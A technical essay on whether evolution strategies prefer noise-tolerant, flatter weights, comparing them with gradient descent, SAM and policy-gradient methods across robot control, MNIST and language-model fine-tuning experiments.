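To measure robustness, the researchers averaged each network's reward over 1,000 trials. They then made 1,000 copies of the network with noise added to the weights, scored each copy over 100 trials, and divided the median copy's reward by the original's. A score of 0.5 means that the median copy walks half as well as the original.

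With noise of 0.02, the ES networks kept a significantly larger share of their reward than the networks from either other method (p < 0.01). They were also more robust than the genetic algorithm's networks were to the narrower noise used in that algorithm's training. TRPO's networks were significantly more robust than the genetic algorithm's at either noise level, even though TRPO never adds noise to weights. Lehman and colleagues left the reason for this to future work.

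These results suggest that the noise wasn't small for the humanoid, since all three methods would otherwise have scored close to 1. They also show that networks with equal reward can differ in how sharply the reward falls around them. Averaging over the cloud moves the centre when such differences exist.

The experiment has several limits:

- It covers one task and one network, which is tiny by current standards.
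- The main test used exactly the noise that ES had trained on, so ES had practised for it and TRPO had not.
- Every network received noise of the same absolute size, which favours networks with large weights.
- ES ran at only one noise scale. Lehman and colleagues took σ = 0.02 from Salimans and colleagues, who chose it for performance, so nobody tuned it to make ES look robust. But the experiment can't show that more training noise brings more tolerance.

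The most informative additional experiment would be to run ES with much smaller noise, which should make it behave like gradient ascent. This is hard on the humanoid because its score varies from one episode to the next, and Lehman and colleagues point out that this variation could hide the effect of small weight changes.

### Survival of the flattest

The genetic algorithm produced the networks least tolerant of weight changes, although it is the method most like biological evolution. An experiment on digital evolution suggests why.

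In 2001, Claus Wilke, Chris Adami and colleagues studied digital organisms, which are short computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for processor time. They started two populations from each of 40 ancestor programs, under identical conditions except that one population had a mutation rate four times higher. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the program that came to dominate at the low mutation rate copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart from the high-mutation population.

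The researchers then made the two programs in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. The faster program won at low rates, but in every pair the slower program won once the rate was high enough. The slower programs were on lower but flatter peaks, as in the two-peak comparison in the previous section. Caltech announced the result as "survival of the flattest".

Wilke and Adami (2003) add that a population can raise its average fitness by becoming more robust while its individuals copy themselves more slowly. Similarly, the centre on the ridge in the previous section moved to a point with lower reward, where the average reward of its offspring was higher. Edlund and Adami, in *Evolution of robustness in digital organisms*, followed programs as they adapted to a high mutation rate. In many cases, up to 30% of single mutations ended up having no effect. In *Self-replicating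 artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, lethal mutations also became rarer in neural networks that copy themselves during an experiment with a high mutation rate.

The mutation rate needed to favour the flatter peak is less certain. Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005), in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, repeated the competitions between the 12 pairs and confirmed the result under the original starting conditions. When they randomised the order in which the programs first got processor time, the mutation rate at which the slower program took over rose in eight of the eleven pairs that showed a clear pattern. Its average rose from about 1.4 to 2.0 mutations per copy. Since RNA viruses average about one or fewer, they doubt that the result applies to real viruses.

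In these experiments, selection favors flat peaks only when mutation is frequent enough. The genetic algorithm in the humanoid experiment used very little noise, so it was under little pressure to find flat peaks. ES used nine times as much noise, and it also directly optimizes the average reward of the perturbed policies.

### Later tests on other control tasks

Some later comparisons of ES with policy-gradient methods tested noise other than changes to the weights. *Qualitative Differences Between Evolutionary Strategies and Reinforcement Learning Methods for Control* (2022) added small random changes to the actions of simulated walkers during ES training. The resulting policies tolerated such changes, and on two of three walkers they also performed better. This suggests that training with a disturbance builds tolerance to it, but it isn't evidence about whether ES policies tolerate changes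 to their weights.

Nisioti and colleagues ran the broader test of weight noise. They wanted to know why some methods forget an old task when learning a new one, so they split each training run into 20 stages and changed the task between stages without warning. Depending on the run, the change shifted the sensor readings, altered the physics, reversed the actions or loaded a new level. They compared ES with PPO, several PPO variants, and a genetic algorithm, which they represented by the average of its population's weights.

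They measured a network's tolerance as the noise level at which half of its noisy copies fail. At each noise level, they made 64 copies, adding random noise to each block of weights in proportion to the block's size, and counted how many still solved the task. A copy solved the task if its score was at least halfway between those of an untrained network and the best method. The table gives the average tolerance on four environments as a multiple of PPO's.

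| Environment | Weights | ES | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balance a pole) | 386 | 34 | 15 |
| Acrobot (swing up a two-link arm) | 435 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| MountainCar (drive a weak car uphill) | 371 | 2.7 | 0.32 |
| MiniGrid (find a goal in a room) | 7,758 | 5.6 | 2.3 |

ES tolerated more noise than PPO in all 13 settings built from these environments, with a median of 3.9 times as much. ES still always tolerated more when Nisioti and colleagues defined failure using other thresholds, including versions of Lehman and colleagues' ratio, and the median ranged from 2.2 to 5.7 times as much.

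Nisioti and colleagues tested whether PPO, which follows the slope of the reward, tolerates movement along its own path better than movement in random directions. They moved each PPO network increasingly far along the step it took during the next task, and compared this with random steps of the same size. The networks lost their ability to do the old task at the same distance either way, so random noise does not seem to be an unfair test for PPO.

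On MountainCar, the genetic algorithm ended up with a third of PPO's tolerance because its noise shrank. Nisioti and colleagues had modified the algorithm for this task to reduce its noise whenever the average network fell behind the rest of the population. In all 40 runs, the noise scale stayed at its minimum of 0.00001 for the second half of training. The population became a cluster of near-identical copies, so selection no longer tested the network against noise large enough to break it. ES kept σ fixed at 0.1 and stayed more tolerant than PPO.

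Nisioti and colleagues also trained ES with different noise scales, but they compared only how well it learned and how much it forgot, not how tolerant its networks were. On the four environments in the table, ES learned only at the reported σ of 0.1 and at 0.3. With less noise it mostly stayed at the level of an untrained network, and at ten times the reported σ it collapsed. These tasks therefore leave only a narrow range of σ for testing whether tolerance grows with training noise.

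ES can also get stuck. When the actions were reversed on Acrobot and MountainCar, ES learned only one of the two orderings. Just after the switch, its offspring all scored about the same, so their scores didn't show which way to move the centre. The genetic algorithm, whose population was much more spread out, learned both orderings.

The advantage was much smaller on the two larger networks. These use tanh units, for which Nisioti and colleagues argue that scaling the noise to the weights makes no sense, so they gave every weight the same absolute noise, as Lehman and colleagues had done. One of the networks has 19,590 weights and controls HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Judged by how much the noise changed the network's actions, ES was 1.3 to 1.8 times as tolerant as PPO at a noise scale of 0.03. At 0.1, ES's advantage was significant in only two of four settings.

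The RL policies also ran faster than the ES policies on HalfCheetah, even when the task never changed. Nisioti and colleagues think that the best gaits need finely tuned weights, which would make HalfCheetah a real example of the Narrowing Path. But ES got only 16 updates per task, compared with 300 to 2,400 for PPO with the same amount of simulation, so it may have needed more data.

The largest network, with 1.1 million weights, was trained on Kinetix, a set of physics puzzles presented as pixels. ES learned the puzzles better than PPO on the same budget, but its networks weren't clearly more tolerant of changes to their weights. With noise of 0.02, the scale used in ES training, 6% of the noisy copies of the ES networks failed a puzzle that the original had solved, compared with 7% for PPO and 28% for the genetic algorithm. With noise of 0.04, the figures were 23% for ES and 20% for PPO.

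The size of the weights makes this tie harder to interpret. A typical weight was 3.1 in the ES networks and 0.12 in the PPO networks, so noise of 0.02 is less than 1% of a typical ES weight but about 17% of a typical PPO weight. Relative to their weights, the PPO networks therefore withstood far more noise. On HalfCheetah, PPO's weights were about eight times larger than ES's, so the noise was larger relative to ES's weights, yet ES kept its small lead.

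## How does this preference differ from gradient descent's preference for flat minima?

Gradient descent also tends to leave very sharp regions, even though it adds no noise to the weights. This may be part of the reason TRPO's networks tolerated more weight noise on the humanoid than the genetic algorithm's did. In ES, the preference for tolerant weights is part of the objective F_σ, so it would remain even with an infinite population and infinitely small steps. Gradient descent's objective is the loss itself, which doesn't reward flatness. Its preference comes from taking steps of finite size and, in SGD, from the noise of computing each step on a small batch of data. ES also takes finite, noisy steps, so it has both biases.

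### One loss, many minima

A model with two weights shows the difference. It multiplies its input by y and then by z, and the right answer is the input itself, so the loss is

$$L(y,z)=\tfrac12\,(yz-1)^2$$

Any pair of weights (y, z) whose product is 1 has zero loss. For example, (1, 1) and (4, ¼) are both minima, and they compute the same function. The loss around each minimum curves in only one direction, with curvature y² + z², which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 16 at (4, ¼).

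With infinitely small steps, gradient descent never changes y² − z², so the starting point alone decides which minimum it reaches. Averaging over a cloud breaks the tie:

$$L_\sigma(y,z)=\tfrac12\,(yz-1)^2+\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\,(y^2+z^2)+\tfrac{\sigma^4}{2}$$

With σ = 0.1, the average loss is 0.010 at (1, 1) and 0.080 at (4, ¼), so ES moves along the valley toward (1, 1).

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima*, studied a larger version of this model, with a vector in place of each weight. Zeroth-order methods, which include ES, use only scores, not gradients. Theirs takes each step from a single mirrored pair of noise vectors, like ES with a population of two. They proved that, with tiny steps, the expected imbalance between the two vectors decays at a rate of 2σ². At σ = 0.1 it halves every 35 units of training time (learning rate times number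 of steps), while at σ = 0.001 halving takes about 350,000 units. In their simulation, gradient descent left the trace of the Hessian almost unchanged, and so did the zeroth-order method when σ was close to zero. With σ = 0.1, the trace fell and the loss settled a little above its minimum.

### Large steps limit the sharpest curvature

Gradient descent with steps of ordinary size avoids minima that curve too sharply. On a loss of ½λx², where λ is the curvature, each step multiplies x by 1 − αλ, where α is the learning rate. With α = 0.2 and a curvature of 5, one step lands exactly at the bottom. With a curvature of 12, each step multiplies x by −1.4, so it overshoots the bottom and lands farther away than it started. This happens whenever the curvature exceeds 2/α, which is 10 here.

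The two-weight model illustrates this limit. Suppose gradient descent starts at (4, 0.26), beside a minimum with a curvature of about 16, with α = 0.2. The weights swing from one side of the valley to the other, a little further each time, and the loss climbs from 0.0008 to about 17 in seven steps. The eighth step takes the weights to (0.64, 1.33), and from there they converge to a minimum with a curvature of about 2.4. This minimum is flatter because each step multiplies y² − z² by 1 − α²(yz − 1)². That factor is 1 at the bottom of the valley, but large swings shrink the difference between y² and z².

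When gradient descent trains a neural network on the full dataset at each step, the sharpest curvature rises early in training to about this limit, 2/α. It then hovers there while the loss keeps falling unevenly, a state called the edge of stability. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues documented this pattern in 2021, and Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026) describe it in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*. In 2023, Alex Damian and colleagues explained why training doesn't diverge. When the curvature passes the limit, the weights swing along the sharpest direction, and the swings push them toward lower curvature. The swings then die down, and the curvature starts rising again.

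Theorists now describe the path as ordinary descent confined to the region where the sharpest curvature is below 2/α, and they call this constrained descent the central flow. Its original derivation was heuristic, according to *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026), which derives it as a limit of gradient descent in sharp valleys. In practice, gradient descent follows this limit only approximately. In experiments in *Edge Flow* (2026), the sharpest curvature settled somewhat above 2/α once the curvature in several directions had reached that value.

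Under full-batch gradient descent, curvature tends to rise until it reaches a ceiling, whereas the ES objective penalizes curvature at every level, however small the steps.

### Batch noise usually favours flatter weights

The link between noisy updates and flat minima is older than this theory. In 2016, Nitish Keskar and colleagues connected training on large batches, which makes updates less noisy, with sharp minima and worse performance on new data. Cohen and colleagues later found that under SGD the sharpest curvature levels off below 2/α, and at lower values when batches are smaller.

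Liao and colleagues derive the size of this gap. Batch noise keeps the weights swinging along the sharpest direction even when that direction is stable, and the swings push the curvature down. The curvature S at which the two effects balance is

$$S\approx\frac{2}{\alpha}-\frac{\alpha\,b\,v}{4s}$$

Here v is the variance of the batch noise along the sharpest direction, b is how strongly swings reduce curvature, and s is how fast training would otherwise increase it. With the full dataset, v is zero and the ceiling is again 2/α. The derivation assumes that only one direction is at the edge. Liao and colleagues report that the formula agrees with measurements on several networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

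Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, dispute that SGD seeks flatness. When the step size α is small, SGD approximately minimises the loss plus α/4 times the average squared length of the batch gradient. Among minima with equal loss, it therefore prefers those where the gradient varies least from batch to batch. These are the flattest minima only if the noise in the training labels is equally strong in every output.

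Xu and colleagues also solved the case of deep linear networks, which extend the two-weight model to longer chains of matrices. If the labels for one output are ten times as noisy as those for another, a deep network ends up with a Hessian trace roughly ten times the lowest possible value. Small nonlinear networks, including a transformer, also became sharper as the label noise became more uneven. In the linear network, this sharpening stopped when they switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent, which suggests that batch noise caused it. Their theory covers only small steps, so it doesn't explain the edge of stability.

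ES differs from SGD when label noise is uneven. In the deep linear network, the trace of the Hessian at each minimum depends on the weights and the inputs. Uneven label noise doesn't change it, so the penalty in the ES objective would still favor the flattest minimum.

### The random directions in ES limit the total curvature

ES also has a bias from the noise in its updates, because each step depends on a limited number of random directions. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization at the Edge of Stability*, analysed the version with one mirrored pair per step. On a quadratic loss its average step equals the gradient step, so the average path has the same limit as gradient descent. Individual runs scatter around that path, and the scatter can grow even when the average path is stable. For the scatter to stay bounded, α must be below a critical value α* that depends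 on every curvature:

$$\frac{2}{\mathrm{tr}\,H+2\lambda_{\max}}\;\le\;\alpha^{*}\;\le\;\frac{2}{\mathrm{tr}\,H}$$

Here H is the Hessian of the loss and λ_max is the sharpest curvature. In a large network the trace of H is often much larger than λ_max, so the limit applies to total curvature.

Song and colleagues trained a convolutional network on part of CIFAR-10 with both methods. The sharpest curvature settled near 2/α under gradient descent, while the trace settled slightly below 2/α under the zeroth-order method. When they raised the learning rate during training, the loss spiked and the trace dropped sharply, then climbed back to its new, lower limit. They saw the same behaviour in other architectures, including a vision transformer. Momentum lets gradient descent tolerate more curvature, but it makes the zeroth-order method less stable by accumulating the random errors.

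In one experiment, Song and colleagues separated the bias of the updates from the bias of the objective by varying σ while keeping α fixed. The trace rose to the stability limit when σ was 0.001 or below, but levelled off far below it when σ was 0.003 or above. They attribute this to the curvature penalty in the smoothed objective.

Most versions of ES average over many offspring, which weakens the bias from update noise. If each step averages M mirrored pairs, the variance of its random part falls by a factor of M, and the limit on the trace rises to about 2M/α. With enough pairs, the ordinary limit on the sharpest direction becomes the stricter of the two. The penalty in the objective doesn't depend on population size, so it accounts for more of the bias when the population is large.

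### Average, sharpest and worst

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020, is a gradient method designed to find flat minima. It tries to minimise the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights. To approximate the point where the loss is highest, it takes one step of length ρ uphill along the gradient. It then computes the gradient at that point and uses it to update the original weights.

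ES and SAM can rank two minima differently. Suppose σ = ρ = 0.1 and a loss has two minima, both with zero loss. The first is a trench, with a curvature of 10 in one direction and 0 in the other. The second is a bowl, with a curvature of 6 in both directions.

| | Trench (10 and 0) | Bowl (6 and 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss over the cloud (ES) | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Worst loss within distance 0.1 (SAM) | 0.05 | 0.03 |
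| Largest stable step, gradient descent | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Largest stable step, one mirrored pair | 0.067 | 0.083 |

The ES objective favours the trench because its total curvature is lower, 10 against 12. SAM favours the bowl because its maximum curvature is lower. Gradient descent with a step of 0.25 can stay in the bowl but not in the trench. The noise in ES updates also makes the trench less stable than the bowl, so with only two weights, the ES objective favours the trench while the update noise favours the bowl.

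The disagreement grows with the number of weights. Suppose one minimum has a curvature of 1,000 in a single direction and is flat in all others, while another has a curvature of 0.01 in each of a million directions. The traces are 1,000 and 10,000, so the ES penalty is ten times larger for the second minimum, but SAM's worst nearby loss is 100,000 times larger for the first. ES can therefore prefer a network that has a few directions in which a small, deliberate change to the weights would ruin its performance, since random noise has only a small component in any one direction.

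The contrast with SAM is weaker for small batches. Zhang, Li and colleagues cite a proof that SAM penalises the trace when each batch contains a single example.

### How closely ES follows SGD on MNIST

If the curvature penalty is strong, ES should drift away from SGD's path. Zhang, Clune and Stanley compared the two paths on MNIST, using the network of 3.3 million weights described earlier and σ = 0.002, the value that worked best in preliminary trials.

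One experiment tested how the inaccuracy of the ES gradient estimate affects training by running SGD with random noise added to each exact gradient. The noise reduced the gradient's correlation with the original to 3.9%, the same as for the ES estimate with 10,000 offspring. The accuracy curve of this noisy SGD was almost identical to that of ES, including the small fluctuations, which must therefore have come from the batches of images that both methods shared.

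The stand-in is fast enough to predict longer runs. After 40,000 steps, SGD reached 99.11% accuracy, while the stand-in reached 98.39% with a correlation of 4% and 98.99% with a correlation of 20%. A real ES estimate needed about 274,000 offspring to reach a 20% correlation.

We can check whether curvature contributed to these low correlations by calculating what they would be without it. If the reward had no curvature, an estimate from M random directions in d dimensions would have a correlation of about √(M/(M + d)) with the true slope. If Zhang, Clune and Stanley used mirrored pairs, as Salimans and colleagues do, 10,000 offspring provide 5,000 directions, and the formula gives 3.9%. For 274,000 offspring it gives 20.0%. Both figures match the measurements, so the shortage of random directions can explain all of the error, and smoothing changed the direction of a single step very little.

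This fits Raisbeck and colleagues' argument that ES mostly follows the ordinary gradient. But the MNIST experiment can't rule out a preference for tolerant weights, because it compared accuracy, not tolerance. A slight bias toward flatter weights could also add up over thousands of steps while the random errors cancel. The MNIST experiment also used a σ of only 0.002, a tenth of the value used on the humanoid, and Zhang, Clune and Stanley expected ES to follow the gradient less closely as σ grows.

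They also removed the batch noise from ES by scoring each offspring on its own random set of images. Accuracy after 2,000 steps rose from 96.99% to 97.44%, and the learning curve became smoother than SGD's. So ES normally has SGD's batch noise as well as its own, because all the offspring share the batch's error and a larger population can't average it out.

### Do zeroth-order methods end up at flatter minima?

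Zhang, Li and colleagues proved that when the loss is smooth and convex (bowl-shaped overall), their method approaches whichever of the best solutions has the lowest Hessian trace. Neural networks don't have convex losses, though the result also holds within a convex neighbourhood. The guarantee needs a number of steps that grows with the fourth power of the number of weights, so we can't conclude much from it about training runs of practical length.

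Their experiments gave mixed results. On two classification tasks with convex losses and 10,000 weights, gradient descent and the zeroth-order method reached similar loss and accuracy, but the zeroth-order method ended with a lower trace. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, a language model with 355 million weights, on three text classification tasks, using the full training set at every step to exclude batch noise. Both methods reduced the trace, but in most cases gradient descent ended with a lower trace, lower loss and higher accuracy.

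Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that gradient descent found flatter solutions because of its large learning rate. Gradient descent's lower loss could also explain the difference. In classification, the usual loss flattens out as a model becomes confident in correct answers, so the method that fits the data better can look flatter for that reason alone. Either way, a curvature penalty in the objective doesn't guarantee that a zeroth-order method will find a flatter solution than gradient descent.

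The way a method processes scores can also change which solution it reaches. *Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Gollapudi, Bertino and Oh, 2026) describes fine-tuning a smaller RoBERTa with one mirrored pair per step, clipping each training example's contribution so that hard or mislabelled examples counted for less. On SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose from 80.9% to about 83%, even though the loss rose from 0.45 to 0.70. The clipped models settled in a different region of weights. Clipping the batch average gave only 81.1%, so the effect may not carry over to ES with ranks, which limits the influence of each offspring, not each example.

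### The same function at different scales

Flatness also has a problem as a measure, because the minima (1, 1) and (4, ¼) compute the same function, yet one is eight times as sharp as the other. Many real networks allow the same kind of rescaling. In a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, we can multiply the weights going into a layer by ten and divide the weights coming out by ten without changing any output.

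Xu and colleagues credit Laurent Dinh and colleagues' 2017 paper *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* with the first proof that rescaling creates sharp minima. They extend the proof to a wider family of changes that leave the loss the same, and show that these changes can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp. Sharpness alone therefore can't determine how a network performs on new data.

ES distinguishes between rescaled copies of a network because its noise is the same size for every weight. In the two-weight model, it moves from (4, ¼) to (1, 1), which makes the model more tolerant of noise without changing its outputs. This helps only if someone will later round or disturb the weights. If the noise were proportional to each weight, every minimum in this model would have the same average loss, so ES would not favour any of them.

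With fixed noise, ES also favors large weights when the scale of the output doesn't matter. Suppose a classifier has one weight w and answers "yes" when w times its input is positive, and the right answer is "yes" for every positive input. Any positive w is perfect. With σ = 0.1, 84% of the offspring answer correctly if w = 0.1, and 99.9% do if w = 0.3. ES therefore increases w although the classifier already works, until the noise is too small relative to w to matter. In the two-weight model, the output must equal a particular number, and the penalty of (σ²/2)(y² + z²) instead pulls the weights toward zero, like weight decay.

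Like the classifier, policies that take their highest-scoring action and language models that always choose the most probable next word behave the same if all their final scores are multiplied by ten. Salimans and colleagues use weight decay to keep the weights from growing, but Qiu and colleagues leave it out of their language-model version, so nothing in the algorithm prevents that growth. A test of whether their models became more tolerant should therefore measure the noise relative to the size of the weights. This can matter a lot, as with the Kinetix networks in the previous section, where ES's weights were far larger than PPO's.

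### Noise in weights and noise in actions

Policy-gradient methods also average over noise, but they add it to the actions rather than the weights. Salimans and colleagues consider these two ways of smoothing the reward quite similar, and note that a method could use both.

Action noise changes at every step, while weight noise lasts for the whole episode. Suppose a robot walks down a corridor for 100 steps and can't see the walls. If action noise pushes it sideways by about 0.1 at random on each step, the pushes partly cancel, and it typically drifts by 0.1 × √100 = 1. If weight noise gives it a constant sideways bias of 0.1, it drifts by 10. Weight noise therefore selects more strongly for policies that avoid or correct consistent errors.

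Persistent noise also makes ES explore differently. Salimans and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with ES and saw a wide variety of gaits, including walking sideways and backwards, which they never saw with TRPO.

Weight noise doesn't always change what a policy does, and ES stalls when all its offspring behave alike. On some Atari games, Salimans and colleagues found that noisy copies of a standard network always took the same action, whatever was on the screen. They fixed this with virtual batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network using a fixed set of reference images. This made the policy more sensitive to small changes in the image early in training, so the offspring tried more actions. On some robot tasks they divided the continuous actions into discrete steps, so that a small weight change could cause a jump in behaviour. In both cases they had to make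 the policies more sensitive before ES could learn well, although its objective favours policies that tolerate weight changes.

Policy-gradient methods can reduce their own noise. As a policy comes to choose its most likely action almost every time, the pressure to tolerate random actions fades. Similarly, the pressure to tolerate weight changes fades in evolution strategies (ES) that learn the noise scale σ and shrink it. ES with fixed noise can reduce the effect of its noise only by changing the weights, either by finding a region that tolerates the noise or by making the weights larger.

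## Does the preference appear when evolution strategies fine-tune large language models?

The published evidence doesn't settle this. ES noise does a lot of damage to a language model late in training, so the smoothed objective penalizes weights that can't tolerate it. But the model also becomes more sensitive to that noise during training, and nobody appears to have compared its sensitivity with that of an equally good model trained with RL.

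### The Countdown experiment

Qiu and colleagues ran their main comparison on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must use arithmetic to combine a few given numbers into a target number. They fine-tuned seven models with ES and with several versions of PPO and GRPO. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Best RL result | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B weights | 0.1 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
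| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B | 0.7 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen-2.5, 3B | 10.0 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5, 7B | 31.2 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2, 1B | 0.4 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2, 3B | 3.2 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

ES scored highest on every model, though by less than a point on the smallest. It used the same settings for every model, with 30 offspring, σ = 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.0005. For the RL methods, Qiu and colleagues searched a small grid of settings for each model and kept the best, so RL got more tuning than ES.

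These accuracies are for the centre with no noise added, so they don't show whether the centre tolerates noise. Qiu and colleagues argue that it should, because ES optimises a distribution of models. They also expect this to protect the model against adversarial attacks and damage from later fine-tuning. They cite Lehman and colleagues' humanoid result as evidence of the tolerance, rather than a measurement of their own models.

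### Is the noise too small to matter?

A σ of 0.001 is a twentieth of the noise used on the humanoid. For noise this small, the penalty is roughly the total curvature times σ²/2, or 0.0000005. The total curvature must be about 20,000 to lower the average reward by 0.01, which is one percentage point if the reward is the share of puzzles solved.

In a model with 7 billion weights, noise of about 0.001 per weight lowers the average reward by a percentage point if the curvature averages only about 0.000003 per weight. The noise in one such weight lowers the reward by about a trillionth, but these losses add up across all 7 billion. The noise also puts the offspring about 84 units from the centre. It could have almost no effect or severely damage performance, depending on how many weights the task is sensitive to.

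Dailey and colleagues measured the effect by using ES with Qiu and colleagues' settings to fine-tune the 7-billion-weight Qwen model for 500 steps, once on Countdown and once on 4 × 4 Sudoku. Every 100 steps they saved the centre, made 300 noisy copies of it at each of several noise scales up to 0.002, and scored the copies on the 800 training problems.

Before fine-tuning, adding noise to the weights left the average score about the same. Wider noise only spread the scores out, with some copies doing better than the original and some worse. After 100 steps of fine-tuning, noise clearly lowered the average, and after 500 steps it did so even more. On Sudoku, the copies made at σ = 0.001 after 500 steps scored several standard deviations below the unperturbed model. The noise therefore isn't negligible for the trained model, and the penalty in the ES objective is large.

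### Every offspring is worse, and the centre still improves

Early in these runs, a substantial fraction of the offspring outscored the centre. Partway through, that fraction fell to almost zero and stayed there while the centre kept improving. If each offspring had an even chance of beating the centre, all 30 in a step would fail about once in a billion steps.

Dailey and colleagues found the same effect in a second language model, OLMo 2, and in a network of 60,000 weights trained from scratch to read handwritten digits. The effect is strongest when every step uses the same large set of problems. With fewer problems, the scores are noisier, and an offspring sometimes scores higher than the centre by chance.

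The centre can still improve because a loss shared by all the offspring doesn't change the step, as in the two-weight example in the first section. Suppose the reward curves downward equally in every direction. The noise vectors have almost exactly the same length, so if the curvature lowers the offspring's reward by 0.3 on average, that loss varies between offspring by only about 0.000005. The other differences in reward come from the slope.

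Real curvature varies with direction, so Dailey and colleagues checked whether offspring at σ = 0.001 still carry information about the slope. They scored the same 300 noise directions at every noise scale. Directions that scored relatively well at large scales also tended to score relatively well at small ones, even where every large step scored below the centre.

But knowing which directions are better isn't enough to match ES. In another run, they moved the centre along only the best of the 30 noise vectors, scaled down to the length of a normal ES step. The model improved, but clearly less than with the usual weighted average.

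### What the averaging does

Dailey and colleagues explain why averaging helps by splitting each noise vector into a part along the slope of the reward, with signed length u, and a part perpendicular to it. If the reward is a straight slope, an offspring's z-score is u. ES multiplies each noise vector by its z-score, so the part along the slope becomes u × u, which is never negative and averages 1. The perpendicular part is random and unrelated to u, so its product with u averages zero.

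The movement along the slope therefore adds up across the offspring, while the perpendicular movement partly cancels. With learning rate α, the average step along the slope is α for any population size. The perpendicular movement is about α√(d/N), which shrinks as the population grows. For 7 billion weights and 30 offspring, it is still about 15,000 times as large as the movement along the slope. Language models evidently tolerate a great deal of random movement in their weights, and this movement takes the weights far from their starting values.

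Two things weaken the useful part of the step. One is jaggedness. Along a random line through the weights, accuracy jumps up and down over distances much shorter than the noise, even though the model always picks its most probable next word. Dailey and colleagues treat this as random measurement error with standard deviation σ_ξ. The other is uneven curvature, which makes some offspring lose more than others for reasons unrelated to the slope. With Q for the table of downward curvatures and g for the slope, the fraction of the step that survives is

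$$\rho=\frac{\sigma\|g\|}{\sqrt{\sigma^2\|g\|^2+\tfrac{\sigma^4}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(Q^2)+\sigma_\xi^2}}$$

and the centre's expected gain per step, leaving out smaller terms, is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta F]\approx\alpha\rho\|g\|-\frac{\alpha^2}{2N}\,\mathrm{tr}\,Q$$

The first term is the gain from moving along the slope. The second is the loss from the perpendicular movement, which has the same form as the offspring's average loss, (σ²/2) tr Q, but with α²/N in place of σ². Qiu and colleagues set α to half of σ, so with 30 offspring the centre loses 1/120 as much as an offspring does on average. If the offspring score 0.24 below the centre on average, the perpendicular movement lowers the centre's score by 0.002, and a modest slope can make up for that.

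This also explains why adding offspring soon stops helping. On Sudoku, the gain per step levelled off at about 30 offspring. Larger populations kept shortening the step, but by then the step's length was reducing the gain only slightly.

The formula for ρ shows why ES needs noise that hurts its own offspring. When σ is too small, the jaggedness drowns out the slope. When it is too large, the uneven curvature does. Dailey and colleagues tried σ = 0.0001 and 0.00025, at which some offspring did beat the centre, and the model improved much less than at 0.001. The best noise scale in their formula is

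$$\sigma_*=\left(\frac{2\sigma_\xi^2}{\mathrm{tr}(Q^2)}\right)^{1/4}$$

At that scale, nearly all the offspring are usually worse than the centre. In this account, this is a side effect of noise wide enough to reveal the slope.

### The penalty grows during training

The curvature penalty, F(θ) − F_σ(θ), is the gap between the centre's score and the average offspring's score. It starts near zero and grows throughout the run, whereas we might expect it to stay small or shrink if ES only favoured tolerant weights.

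That doesn't refute the preference, because ES maximises the offspring's average score rather than minimising the gap between their score and the centre's. If a centre goes from 0.10 to 0.80 while its offspring go from 0.10 to 0.60, the smoothed objective has improved by 0.50, even though the centre is now far more fragile. The preference would show up only in a comparison between centres. If two centres both score 0.80, ES should favour the one whose offspring score higher.

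The gap can also grow even if noise affects no more of the network's answers. Suppose noise makes a model give a fresh answer to one puzzle in ten, and fresh answers are right 10% of the time. A model that solves 10% of the puzzles without noise still solves 10% with it, while a model that solves 80% drops to 73% because it has more correct answers to lose. The untrained Qwen model may look tolerant on Sudoku partly because it solves few puzzles even without noise.

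Dailey and colleagues' model of training doesn't require a preference for tolerance. It assumes that the curvature Q is the same everywhere near the centre, so the penalty can't affect which way the centre moves. Curvature clearly changes over a full run, since the gap grows, but nobody has measured whether ES avoids the places where curvature would grow fastest.

A version of the humanoid experiment for language models would help answer this question. It would involve training one base model with ES and with GRPO until both reach the same reward, adding the same noise to both sets of weights, and comparing how much reward each keeps. No such result appears to have been published. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained language models with both methods, using the same z-scored ES. The test needs this kind of pair, but the paper studies how far each method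 moves the weights.

The measurement isn't difficult. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) reports the size of disturbance to the weights at which the loss on unseen text rises by a fixed amount, for each of 72 language models with 30 to 600 million weights. The models were trained with two gradient-based methods, AdamW and Muon, and none were trained with ES.

*ESSAM* (2026) adds an explicit search for flat regions to ES by combining it with sharpness-aware maximisation, the counterpart of SAM for maximising a reward. The aim is to improve mathematical reasoning in language models. The extra step would add little if averaging over the cloud of perturbed weights already gave as much flatness as a language model could use.

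### Does the curvature sit in a few directions?

The number of directions that carry the curvature affects what kind of tolerance ES could produce, but the total curvature doesn't show that number. In *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2026) offer a more specific version of Qiu and colleagues' guess about why 30 offspring are enough. They propose that only a small set of directions has much curvature in fine-tuning, and that this set doesn't grow in proportion to the size of the model.

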